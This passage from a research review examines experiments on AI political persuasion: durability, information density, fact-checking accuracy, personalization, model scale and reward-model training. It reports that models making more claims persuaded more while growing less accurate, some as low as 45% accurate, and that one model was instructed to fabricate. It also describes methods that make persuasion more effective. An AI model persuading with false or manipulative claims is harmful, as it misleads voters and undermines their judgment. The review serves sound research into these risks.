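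None of these tests varied how carefully people thought while keeping the arguments the same. An experiment could do this by asking some participants to write down the strongest objection to each of the AI's claims before continuing, then following up with everyone several months later.

### Canvassing and the first week

The durability of human canvassing and AI conversations is hard to compare because the studies start measuring at different times. In Kalla and Broockman's experiments on immigration, about 70% of the effect on policy views remained after three to six months, compared with about 40% after one month for GPT-4o. But their first survey came a week after the conversation. If canvassing also loses much of its effect within a few days, the 70% figure leaves that loss out. The AI studies measure from the end of the conversation, so their figures include it.

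It is fairer to compare the effects that remain. Using the earlier rough conversion, with a standard deviation of 27 points, the canvassing effect was about 1.6 points after a month and 2.2 points after three to six months. GPT-4o's effect was 3 to 4 points after a month, and the newer models' effect was 1.9 points after five to ten months. On these figures, an AI conversation that moves opinions by 13 points on the day may have about the same lasting effect as a canvasser's visit, even though the canvassing averages include people who opened the door but declined to talk.

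The human persuaders in the British experiments left no detectable effect, which is puzzling if conversations with people have especially durable effects. Their style does not explain this, since they reported relying more on stories, values or open questions than on facts in most of their conversations, much as successful canvassers do. However, they were typing to strangers who had signed up for a paid study, whereas canvassers go to people's doors and ask about their experiences. The topics also differed. Kalla and Broockman's canvassers discussed a group that many voters were somewhat prejudiced against, and a changed feeling about a group may last longer than a changed opinion about a policy.

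## Why do the conversations persuade, and does it matter whether the claims are true?

In the British contest between humans and AI, both sides argued for the same policies, and the most visible difference was that the AI produced more factual material. Hackenburg and colleagues think this is why the AI won. They measure factual material as information density, the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in a conversation. "Rents rose by 9% last year" counts as such a claim, but "everyone deserves a decent home" does not. If the number of claims is what persuades, a persuader who runs out of true ones could continue with false ones.

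### Counting and checking the claims

For the *Science* experiments, GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the 668,823 messages that the persuading models had sent. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a brief reason and links to its sources. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. That cut-off is lenient, but using the full scale led to the same conclusions.

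To validate the method, two professional fact-checkers checked 198 of the messages. Their counts of claims correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, and their accuracy ratings correlated with the automated ones at 0.84. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together.

This is good agreement, but it does not rule out a constant error. The correlation would be the same if the automated checker had marked every claim 10 points too low. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the researchers chose them to cover the full range from no claims to ten and from false to true. Two raters agree more easily on such a varied set than on typical messages, which are more alike.

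The accuracy figures are therefore better for comparing conditions than for judging how often AI systems are wrong. For example, when GPT-4.5 was told to focus on facts, the checker rated 56% of its claims accurate in the second study and 72% in the third, although both studies drew on the same set of issues.

### Eight ways to argue

In each *Science* conversation, the model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt contained only the instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and the other seven described particular strategies. The table compares each strategy's persuasive effect with the basic prompt's, averaged over all the studies, and gives the number of claims per conversation in the third study.

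| Strategy | What the model should do | Effect compared with basic prompt (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | +2.3 | 21.8 |
| Free choice | Use any or none of the other strategies | +1.4 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.3 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | Tell personal experiences and stories | 0.0 | 6.9 |
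| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | – | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the listener's own moral values | −0.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.5 | 2.4 |

The information prompt moved opinions by 10.60 points compared with the control group, and the basic prompt moved them by 8.34. The two strategies that did worse than the basic prompt also had the fewest claims.

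Moral appeals and careful listening may still be effective. Kalla and Broockman's canvassers persuaded people when they exchanged stories, but not when they only made arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such methods may be less effective when an AI uses them, for example because people see it as less empathic. The conversations also lasted at most ten turns, so a model that spent the first few asking questions had less time left to argue.

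Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points in persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be anywhere from very weak to nearly perfect. The interval is wide despite tens of thousands of participants because the correlation is based on only eight strategies.

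The 0.30 points per claim is an average, and the rate varies a good deal. In the second round of the first study, the information prompt added about 6 claims to the basic prompt's total and 2.7 points to its effect, or 0.4 points per claim. In the third study, it added 17 claims and 2.8 points, or 0.16 points per claim. The returns seem to diminish as claims are added, so an AI that makes 100 claims would probably move people by less than 30 points.

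The norms prompt also fits the pattern badly. In the third study, it produced nearly as many claims as the debate prompt and almost three times as many as the basic prompt, yet it was 0.9 points less persuasive than the basic prompt. Perhaps people care less about how many others support a policy than about what the policy would do. If so, the content of the claims matters as well as their number.

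Each participant was randomly assigned a strategy, but the number of claims the model made was not randomized. A model told to use facts may also write longer messages or sound more like an expert, and either could be what persuades people.

### Slowing the AI down

The contest with human experts included a more direct test. Some participants talked with an AI that was limited to roughly the speed and message length of a human debater. It waited 92 seconds on average before each reply and aimed for about 51 words instead of its usual 294.

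Imposing the delay was easy, but the models did not reliably keep to a word limit. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave each model a new limit every day, so that its average over the whole experiment would end up close to the debaters'. If $E$ is the debaters' average length, $M_t$ the model's average so far and $p_t$ the share of the planned conversations already completed, the new limit is

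$$\ell_t = \frac{E - p_t M_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Suppose a model has averaged 60 words per message over the first 40% of its conversations. To finish with an average of 51, it must average (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words over the rest. In the actual experiment, the messages averaged 55 words.

The limits cut the AI's claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation and reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5). Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of 1.7 points.

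This is stronger evidence than the comparison between strategies because the models had the same instruction to rely on facts in both versions, and participants were randomly assigned to the fast or the slow one. The limits on length and speed must therefore have caused the loss. People exchanged 6.4 turns with the slow AI and 6.5 with the fast one, so shorter conversations don't explain it.

However, the experiment does not show that the missing *claims* caused the loss. The slow AI also wrote less than a fifth as many words, which left less room to explain anything, and it kept people waiting for a minute and a half at a time. On 100-point scales, participants rated its arguments about 12 points weaker and felt they had learned about 12 points less. They also felt less understood (by 6.8 points) and enjoyed the conversation less (by 6.4), though the AI seemed more human to them (by 7.5).

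Hackenburg and colleagues take the larger drops in the first two ratings as a sign that the limits worked mainly by removing information. This interpretation is reasonable, but people who have not changed their minds are also likely to say that the arguments were weak.

A better reason to focus on claims is that the number of claims predicts persuasion more strongly than the number of words when one statistical model includes both. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect ($R^2 = 0.89$). That analysis allowed for diminishing returns by using a logarithmic scale, on which going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40.

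The debaters' tie with the slowed-down AI is harder to explain this way. After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of 4 or 5. The slowed-down AI made about 12. If the number of claims had affected persuasion in the same way for both, the debaters should have trailed by roughly 3.5 points. Perhaps people choose their few claims better or fit them more closely to what the other person just said. In an analysis that included the slowed-down AI, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, though the margin of error just includes zero. The number of claims therefore seems to explain much of the AI's advantage over humans, but not everything that makes a persuader effective.

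Confident wording does not seem to explain why the conversations persuade. In the quiz study with paid human persuaders, Schoenegger and colleagues had linked Claude's advantage partly to its use of emphatic words such as "completely". In the British experiments, the AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders did, and adjusting for their use did not reduce its lead.

### Taking the facts away

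Another test of whether facts matter comes from Canada and Poland, where Lin and colleagues told some of their models to persuade people without using facts or evidence.

The clearest result concerns the Canadian Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre. The share of participants who said they would vote for him was 9.8 percentage points higher among those who had talked with an ordinary pro-Poilievre AI than among those who had talked with an AI supporting his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney. In conversations without facts, this gap was 6.9 points smaller, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

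The instruction made no significant difference to the share who would vote for Carney or for either candidate in Poland. Those results are weak evidence that facts were unimportant, because voting intentions change only when someone switches, and the margins of error were wide enough to hide a substantial loss. Still, the results for only one of the four candidates clearly support the idea that an AI needs facts to win votes.

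*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* also attributes the reduction to facts and evidence. In its experiment, calling the AI a human expert made no difference. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because something else, such as the AI's patience, could also have caused the reduction.

In the experiments after the Trump and Kirk shootings, a conversation lowered belief in a plot more than a list of the known facts did, which suggests that facts alone are not enough. The list could not respond to each person's reasons for suspecting a plot. This is consistent with the tie between the debaters and the slowed-down AI, where a few well-chosen claims may have been as persuasive as a dozen others.

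### More claims, less accuracy

The checker rated 81% of claims in the *Science* experiments as accurate, but the share was lower for the most persuasive combinations. The table shows how the results for four models in the third study changed when they received the information prompt instead of another strategy.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate | Persuasive effect (points) |
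|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

Every model made more claims, persuaded people more and was less accurate. The 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

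A simple explanation is that an AI asked for 30 facts about rent control runs out of good ones before it reaches 30. The errors would then be a by-product of producing so many facts, and would not themselves persuade. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and the *Nature* papers, seems to lean toward this explanation. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," he says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

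Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether fabrication makes a model more persuasive by telling one model, Llama 3.1-405B, to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance, so telling this model to lie did not make it more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test provides little evidence about a model that lies much more.

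Comparing Grok-3 with GPT-4.5 gives a rough test with a larger difference in accuracy. With the information prompt, Grok-3 made about 16 accurate claims per conversation, roughly as many as GPT-4.5. But it made about 19 inaccurate claims to GPT-4.5's 6, and was nearly 4 points less persuasive. The extra false claims evidently didn't give Grok-3 an advantage, though the two models differ in many other ways. Across all the conditions, the researchers also found no sign that inaccurate claims increased persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims.

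These results are about policies, where an honest advocate can usually find real evidence for either side. But when researchers restricted GPT-4o to accurate claims, it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Falsehoods seem to help most when little real evidence supports the position.

### Uneven errors between left and right

Lin and colleagues report that in the election experiments, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for their opponents, although the models had instructions to keep to the truth. Vargiu and Nai, whose commentary Nature Asia quotes, see this as a sign that AI persuasion can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'". A model may unintentionally repeat errors from training text that contains more of them on one side. A fact-checker with a political slant could produce the same pattern,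 so it matters how well its ratings agree with those of people from both camps.

The right-wing models had no consistent advantage in the results for stated vote choice. They should have had one if errors helped to persuade people. Each figure below is the share of people who would vote for a candidate after talking with that candidate's AI, minus the share who would after talking with the opponent's.

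| Country | Left-wing or centrist candidate | Right-wing candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris: 3.1 points | Trump: 2.2 points |
| Canada | Carney: 8.4 points | Poilievre: 9.8 points |
| Poland | Trzaskowski: 9.5 points | Nawrocki: 6.3 points |

This is only a loose check, because the candidates differed in how well known they were and in how many people were willing to consider them. Still, it fits the finding that inaccurate claims bring no special benefit.

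### Can listeners tell the difference?

False claims also seemed to do little to make participants suspicious or harder to persuade. In the British contest, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that the checker had rated inaccurate (correlation 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were equally associated with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about equally associated with persuasion.

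It is not very surprising that false claims can persuade. Someone who reads that a policy cut waiting times by 23% cannot tell from the sentence whether the real figure was 8%, and few people will look it up during the conversation. The number of accurate claims predicted the persuasive effect less well than the number of all claims ($R^2 = 0.75$ versus 0.89), as one would expect if the false claims also persuaded people.

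Together with the earlier results, this suggests that a false claim on a policy question is about as persuasive as a true one. An honest AI would then lose little persuasiveness as long as it had enough true material. But listeners would not protect themselves against a dishonest AI, so accuracy would depend mainly on whoever builds and instructs the model.

People who cannot tell whether a claim is true may still decide how much to trust its source. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics. Its instructions were the same for every participant and included a ban on fabricating evidence, but it persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. This distrust is a crude defence against false claims, because it also makes people discount true ones.

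### Learning, a lucky hit or a show of strength?

If more claims do cause more persuasion, there are at least three possible reasons. People may learn something from each claim and adjust their view a little each time. Or most claims may have no effect, and a longer list is more likely to include the one that matters to a particular listener. Or people may hardly weigh the claims and assume that anyone with so much to say must have a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues mention all three and acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish between them.

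The diminishing returns don't settle the matter. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of being the one that changes a listener's mind. The chance that at least one of $n$ claims succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^n$$

This gives 72% for 12 claims and 98% for 37, so the longer list would be about 1.4 times as effective, which is close to the actual ratio between the fast and the slow AI. But learning would slow down too, as later claims increasingly repeated what the listener had already heard. And an AI that seems very knowledgeable after 20 claims may not seem much more so after 40.

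Some evidence suggests that the conversations persuade people because they learn something. Across the eight strategies in the *Science* experiments, how much people felt they had learned correlated with persuasion at least as strongly as the number of claims did (0.90, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.00). In the later British contest, the AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, as one would expect if the less informed had more to learn. However, people who know little about a subject also have more reason to be impressed by a long list of facts, and people can feel they have learned something when they haven't.

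The norms prompt's result counts against the simplest form of the third explanation. If the number of claims alone made a case seem strong, the norms prompt's 12 claims about what other people think should have been about as persuasive as the debate prompt's 13, but they were about 2 points less persuasive.

To separate the explanations, an experiment would have to vary the number of claims while keeping the length and speed of the messages the same. The AI could make 5 or 30 claims that other people had already rated as strong or weak. Thirty weak claims should persuade people more than 5 strong ones if volume works as a signal, and less if people learn from the evidence.

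To distinguish gradual learning from a lucky hit, where one claim happens to persuade someone, researchers would need participants to rate their opinion after every message. Gradual learning would move most people a little at a time, whereas with lucky hits most would barely move until one claim, which would vary from person to person, caused a sudden jump. The group average could rise just as smoothly in both cases, so researchers would have to look at individual participants. To test directly whether accuracy affects persuasion, they could also replace half the claims with false versions that differed only in their figures, and correct them afterwards.

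## Does tailoring arguments to the individual make them more persuasive?

Personalization means giving an AI data about a person so that it can fit its arguments to them, for example by starting with the claim most likely to change their mind. Political campaigns call this microtargeting. The evidence on it looks contradictory. A well-known experiment is often cited as showing that personal data raised the odds of agreement with an AI by 81%, while a much larger set of experiments found a gain of less than half a point out of 100.

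### What the 81% compares

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 900 people in the United States each debated a proposition, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another participant. The researchers assigned sides at random, regardless of participants' own views. Participants wrote an opening argument, a rebuttal and a conclusion, and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half of the debates, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use this information to make its arguments more convincing.

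The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 40% of people who debate another human end up agreeing with that person. The odds are 40/60, or 0.67. An 81.2% increase raises the odds to 1.21, which corresponds to 55% of people, or 15 more in every hundred.

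The paper also expresses the result as a probability. If one person debates GPT-4 with access to their personal data and another debates a human, GPT-4 will be the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time (1.812/2.812), excluding ties. If the two were equally persuasive, the figure would be 50%.

Both numbers compare GPT-4 *with* personal data to a human *without* it, so they combine the effects of replacing the human and supplying the data. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) makes the common mistake of crediting the whole 81.2% to personalization. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates personalization and gives 1.812/1.219 = 1.49, an increase in the odds of about 49%. In the example above, the data would raise agreement from 45% to 55%.

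The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04) because of a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, give the correct value as p = 0.07, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. They now say that this comparison alone cannot establish that personalization gave GPT-4 an additional advantage. Each group had only 150 people, so personalization may have helped a great deal or not at all.

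### Liking a message and being moved by it

Early support also came from messages matched to personality. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, reported in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. In one, GPT-3 wrote an iPhone advertisement for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone reserved and quiet. The more extraverted participants were, the more they preferred the first ad. The researchers found a similar pattern for openness to experience, but not for agreeableness.

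Participants in these studies mostly rated the messages rather than stating their own opinions before and after reading one. In the most careful study, each of 320 people saw only one phone advertisement and one politician's speech about climate action. They rated messages that matched their personality or politics as more effective, but matching made no significant difference to how much they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

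*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) has the same limitation, since its participants rated how persuasive political advertisements seemed, which is a poor substitute for measuring whether the advertisements changed their minds. In the experiments in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy, but did not consistently change their decisions about donating to charity.

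### Messages written for a demographic profile

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, measured the opinions of 8,587 participants directly. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages, each on one of four political issues. Some participants received a message tailored to as many as nine facts about them, such as age and party. Others received a message tailored to false facts about them, or a generic message.

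Compared with a control group, the accurately tailored messages moved opinions 4.8 points and the generic ones 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Each additional fact about the person added 0.13 points, which was also indistinguishable from zero. Messages tailored to false facts moved opinions only 3.1 points, significantly less than the generic ones. So GPT-4 did use the profiles, and wrong ones seem to have made its messages less persuasive.

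The psychologists Teeny and Matz objected that simple demographic facts were the wrong data and that GPT-4 had barely personalized the messages. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree that richer data might work better, but point out that campaigns can actually obtain demographic facts and that these strongly predict political attitudes.

Predicting what someone thinks is different from knowing which argument will move them, however. Microtargeting can only help if different people respond best to different arguments. If $e_i(a)$ is the effect of argument $a$ on person $i$, the most that perfect targeting can add is

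$$\text{gain} = \text{average}_i\left[\max_a e_i(a)\right] - \max_a\left[\text{average}_i\, e_i(a)\right]$$

The first term is the average effect when each person gets the argument that works best on them, and the second is the average effect when everyone gets the argument that works best on average. Suppose an argument about rents moves young people 10 points and old people 6, while an argument about jobs moves young people 6 and old people 10. With equal numbers of young and old, sending everyone the same argument moves them 8 points on average, while targeting moves them 10, a gain of 2. But if the rent argument moves both groups 10 points and the jobs argument moves both 6, the rent argument is best for everyone and targeting gains nothing.

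*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, suggests that asking which method of personalization works best, and by how much, is more interesting than asking whether personalization can help, because a persuader with personal data has more options than one without. This is true of an ideal persuader, who could ignore the data whenever it didn't help, but GPT-4 was sometimes less persuasive with the data. On sanctions against China, its accurately tailored messages moved opinions 7.3 points and its generic ones 11.9, and on support for NATO it also did significantly worse with the data than without. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that it may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or treated everyone in a group as its most typical member.

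Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for tailored messages in two experiments on immigration and education, with 3,681 participants in total. The experiments were probably large enough to detect a gain of 2 points. The researchers had an AI summarize each message in one sentence and found that the tailored and generic messages made largely the same arguments. GPT-4 had changed the presentation more than the arguments, which may be why tailoring had so little effect.

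### Personal data in a conversation

The *Science* experiments tested three ways of personalizing conversations. The simplest added the participant's first rating and their written reasons for it to the model's instructions. The second trained models on successful conversations, about half of which included those reasons and nine other facts, such as age, ideology and trust in AI. The third used a reward model, a separate model that picked the candidate reply it predicted would be most persuasive and could use the same personal data to do so.

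The table shows some of the 11 separate estimates, each comparing conversations with and without personal data.

| Method and models | Gain from personal data (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data in the instructions, GPT-4o, second round | +0.62 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| Training on conversations, open-source models | +0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| Reward model, open-source models | +0.89 | 0.02 to 1.77 |
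| Training and reward model, open-source models | +0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |
| Reward model, commercial models, third study | +0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |
| All 11 estimates combined | +0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that personalization makes AI conversations slightly more persuasive. Conversations without personal data moved opinions 8.5 points, and using personal data increased that by about 5%, or roughly 0.4 points. An instruction to present many facts added more than five times as much. None of the 11 estimates of personalization's effect was above 1 point, but several of the confidence intervals extend further, so one of the more elaborate methods of personalization might add 1 or 2 points.

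### Do the results really conflict?

A common rough conversion turns an odds ratio into Cohen's d:

$$d \approx \ln(\text{odds ratio}) \times \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi}$$

For the two versions of GPT-4 in the debates, the odds ratio of 1.49 converts to a d of 0.22. With a standard deviation of 27, that would be about 6 points out of 100, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 12 points. The *Science* estimate of 0.43 points falls within that interval, so the two results are compatible. The *Science* estimate is the better guide to how much this kind of data usually adds because it is much more precise.

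The debates could hardly have detected an effect that small, because the groups were small and the scale was coarse. One step on the scale corresponds to 25 points out of 100, so someone who moves from 65 to 70 will probably tick the same box twice.

Personal data may still have helped more in the debates than in the *Science* conversations. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more than for an AI with room for a dozen. According to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the model's writing style was much the same with and without the data, and the researchers suspected that the data had changed which issues it raised. That would be nearly the opposite of Argyle and colleagues' experiments, where tailoring changed the presentation but left the arguments mostly the same.

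The comparison groups also differ, which affects what "personalization" means. Unlike a generic written message, a generic conversation can still respond to the participant. If she types that she opposes a new housing development because the local school is full, the AI can talk about schools even if it didn't have her reasons beforehand. The gain of 0.43 points therefore measures the effect of giving the AI those reasons in advance, and excludes any effect of adapting during the conversation.

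Nobody has measured that second quantity separately, but it is probably no more than 2.9 points, which is how much more persuasive a conversation with GPT-4o was than a written message. It could be larger only if something else about the conversation, such as its length, made the conversation less persuasive.

### Demographics, reasons and memory

Tailoring arguments to demographic facts has the weakest support. These facts roughly predict which side a person is on, but two graduates of the same age and party can oppose the same tax for unrelated reasons. Some experiments measured opinions and gave GPT-4 only demographic or basic political information. The information produced no detectable gain in persuasion or, in the debates, no gain that the researchers could distinguish from chance.

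An AI can tailor its arguments more specifically by responding to a person's stated reasons. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* counts the conspiracy dialogues, in which the AI did this for each believer, as a success for personalization. But the AI did this for everyone who discussed their theory, so the 2024 experiment does not show how much less persuasive it would have been without their reasons. The first *Science* study did compare conversations with and without the participant's reasons, and found gains of between −0.06 and +0.62 points from including them. Knowing these reasons in advance may add little even if they matter a good deal, because people readily give them during the conversation.

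Long memory could give an assistant information that a short survey or a single conversation doesn't. After a year of use, it may know about a person's ill parent, their fear of losing a job, or which arguments changed their mind before. The person might mention none of this in a nine-minute chat about health policy. The small gain from tailoring in the *Science* experiments is therefore weak evidence about the effect of memory, since the personal data came from a short survey.

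In their 2025 review, Hölbling and colleagues found only one study that explicitly used personalization. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) compares an ordinary chatbot with one that receives a participant's demographics and a brief self-portrait, which is far less information than a year of conversations would provide. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) uses people's past records, but to predict how persuasive they will find a message. No known experiment has given an AI someone's chat history or a lasting memory of them and then measured whether their attitudes stay changed.

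Such a follow-up would hardly be practical for the kinds of data tested so far. If 40% of the 0.43 points lasted a month, the same share as for the conversations as a whole, 0.17 points would remain. Judging by the precision of the *Science* experiments, researchers would need more than 250,000 people to have a good chance of detecting that. If memory added 3 points, about 1.2 would remain, and roughly 6,000 people would be enough.

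## Are larger models more persuasive?

Personal data added less than half a point to the effect of a conversation. A bigger model might add more, since larger models do better than smaller ones at many other tasks. Researchers measure a model's size in two ways. One is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The other is the number of arithmetic operations that its training on raw text takes, known as training computation. A common approximation connects the two:

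$$\text{computation} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens of training text}$$

Training Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) took about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations. That is about twice the computation used for Qwen1.5-14B, which has more parameters but was trained on only 4 trillion tokens.

### Single messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, compared 24 models ranging from 70 million to at least 300 billion parameters. In spring 2024, 25,982 American adults rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions. Most first read a message of 150 to 250 words written by one of the models or by a human researcher, while a control group read nothing. The team trained all the open models to follow instructions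 in the same way, so that differences in this training would not be mistaken for effects of size.

A message from a model of average size (38 billion parameters) moved opinions by 5.8 points. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, so a tenfold increase in parameters added

$$1.26 \times \ln(10) \approx 2.9 \text{ points}$$

The returns diminish with size, because each further gain of 2.9 points requires ten times as many parameters. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters adds only as much as going from 1 billion to 10 billion. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the leading commercial models in the experiment, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has only 7 billion parameters.

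Even this trend may overstate the gains from very large models. It implies that, compared with a model with 300 billion parameters, one with 3 trillion would be 2.9 points more persuasive and one with 30 trillion would be 5.8 points more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried other curves, and the best-fitting one flattened out near the top, predicting gains of less than 1 point and 1.25 points respectively. But it fitted only slightly better than the original trend, with an average prediction error of 1.40 compared with 1.47, so it is uncertain how sharply the gains level off.

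The researchers also looked for what made the larger models' messages more persuasive. Each model had a score out of 3 for whether its messages were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. This score significantly predicted a model's effect, but length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not. Models that scored 2 or less seemed not to persuade anyone. In a preprint of the same study, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) report that size no longer significantly predicted persuasion once they adjusted for this score. The leading models already scored 3, so making them larger could not raise their score.

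Coherence is a good explanation of why tiny models fail. It is less useful for predicting what larger models might achieve, because a competent paragraph and a brilliant one would both score 3. The analysis was also exploratory, and the published paper describes coherence only as a possible reason for the larger models' advantage.

### Conversations

In a conversation, a model also has to answer objections and keep producing relevant material, so size might matter more. The *Science* experiments tested 17 models. The largest, Grok-3, took roughly 64,000 times as much computation to train as the smallest.

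| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in computation (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models that their developers post-trained | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The second row is the cleanest evidence about size. A model trained only on raw text needs post-training before it can hold a useful conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues post-trained these models on the same 100,000 ordinary chats, none of which were meant to teach persuasion.

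Commercial developers use their own undisclosed methods, which confounds size with post-training. Suppose a company's larger model gains 2 points from its size, while its smaller model gains 3 from better post-training. The smaller model will then be the more persuasive of the two, even though size helps. Something like this may have happened with GPT-4o. Its March 2025 version moved opinions by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 managed 10.5 and Grok-3 managed 9.1. Yet by the estimates in the paper, GPT-4.5 took about 5 times as much computation to train as GPT-4o, and Grok-3 about 12 times as much. (These estimates are rough. The one for GPT-4.5 relies on remarks by industry insiders.)

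The weak trend among commercial models therefore doesn't show that size has stopped mattering. But the difference between the two groups' trends is larger than chance would easily explain. Confounding could explain it, but so could shrinking gains from size among the largest models, most of which are commercial. However, a curve that was allowed to bend did not predict the results significantly better than a straight line on the logarithmic scale.

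The 1.83 points for conversations is lower than the 2.9 points for messages, but the message experiment included much smaller models, some of which struggled to write anything relevant. For models larger than today's, the best-fitting message curve predicts a gain of less than 1 point per tenfold increase in parameters, which is below the conversational trend.

### Ten or a hundred times the computation

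The conversational trend can be extended to models that don't exist yet. Hackenburg and colleagues start from an effect of 10.6 points for the leading models of the time. If $s$ is the gain per tenfold increase, a model with $k$ times as much computation should have an effect of

$$10.6 + s \times \log_{10}(k)$$

For 100 times the computation, the logarithm is 2, so the overall trend predicts 10.6 + 2 × 1.59 ≈ 13.8 points. The table shows how much this prediction depends on the choice of trend. The ranges reflect only the uncertainty in $s$.

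| Trend used | 10 times the computation (points) | 100 times the computation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 12.2 (11.7 to 12.7) | 13.8 (12.7 to 14.9) |
| Identical post-training | 12.4 (12.0 to 12.9) | 14.3 (13.4 to 15.1) |
| Developers' post-training | 10.9 (9.4 to 12.5) | 11.2 (8.2 to 14.3) |

Based on the overall trend, a hundredfold increase would make the leading models about 30% more persuasive. In the later British contest, limiting an AI to a debater's typing speed and message length reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, which is more than a hundredfold increase would add under any of these trends.

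### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested two kinds of post-training to make models more persuasive. The first was fine-tuning, in which they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from their first study. The second used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

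The team tried fine-tuning and a reward model, separately and together, on a small and a large version of the open model Llama 3.1. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. The reward model added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3, an improvement of almost a third. Combining the two had no detectable extra benefit.

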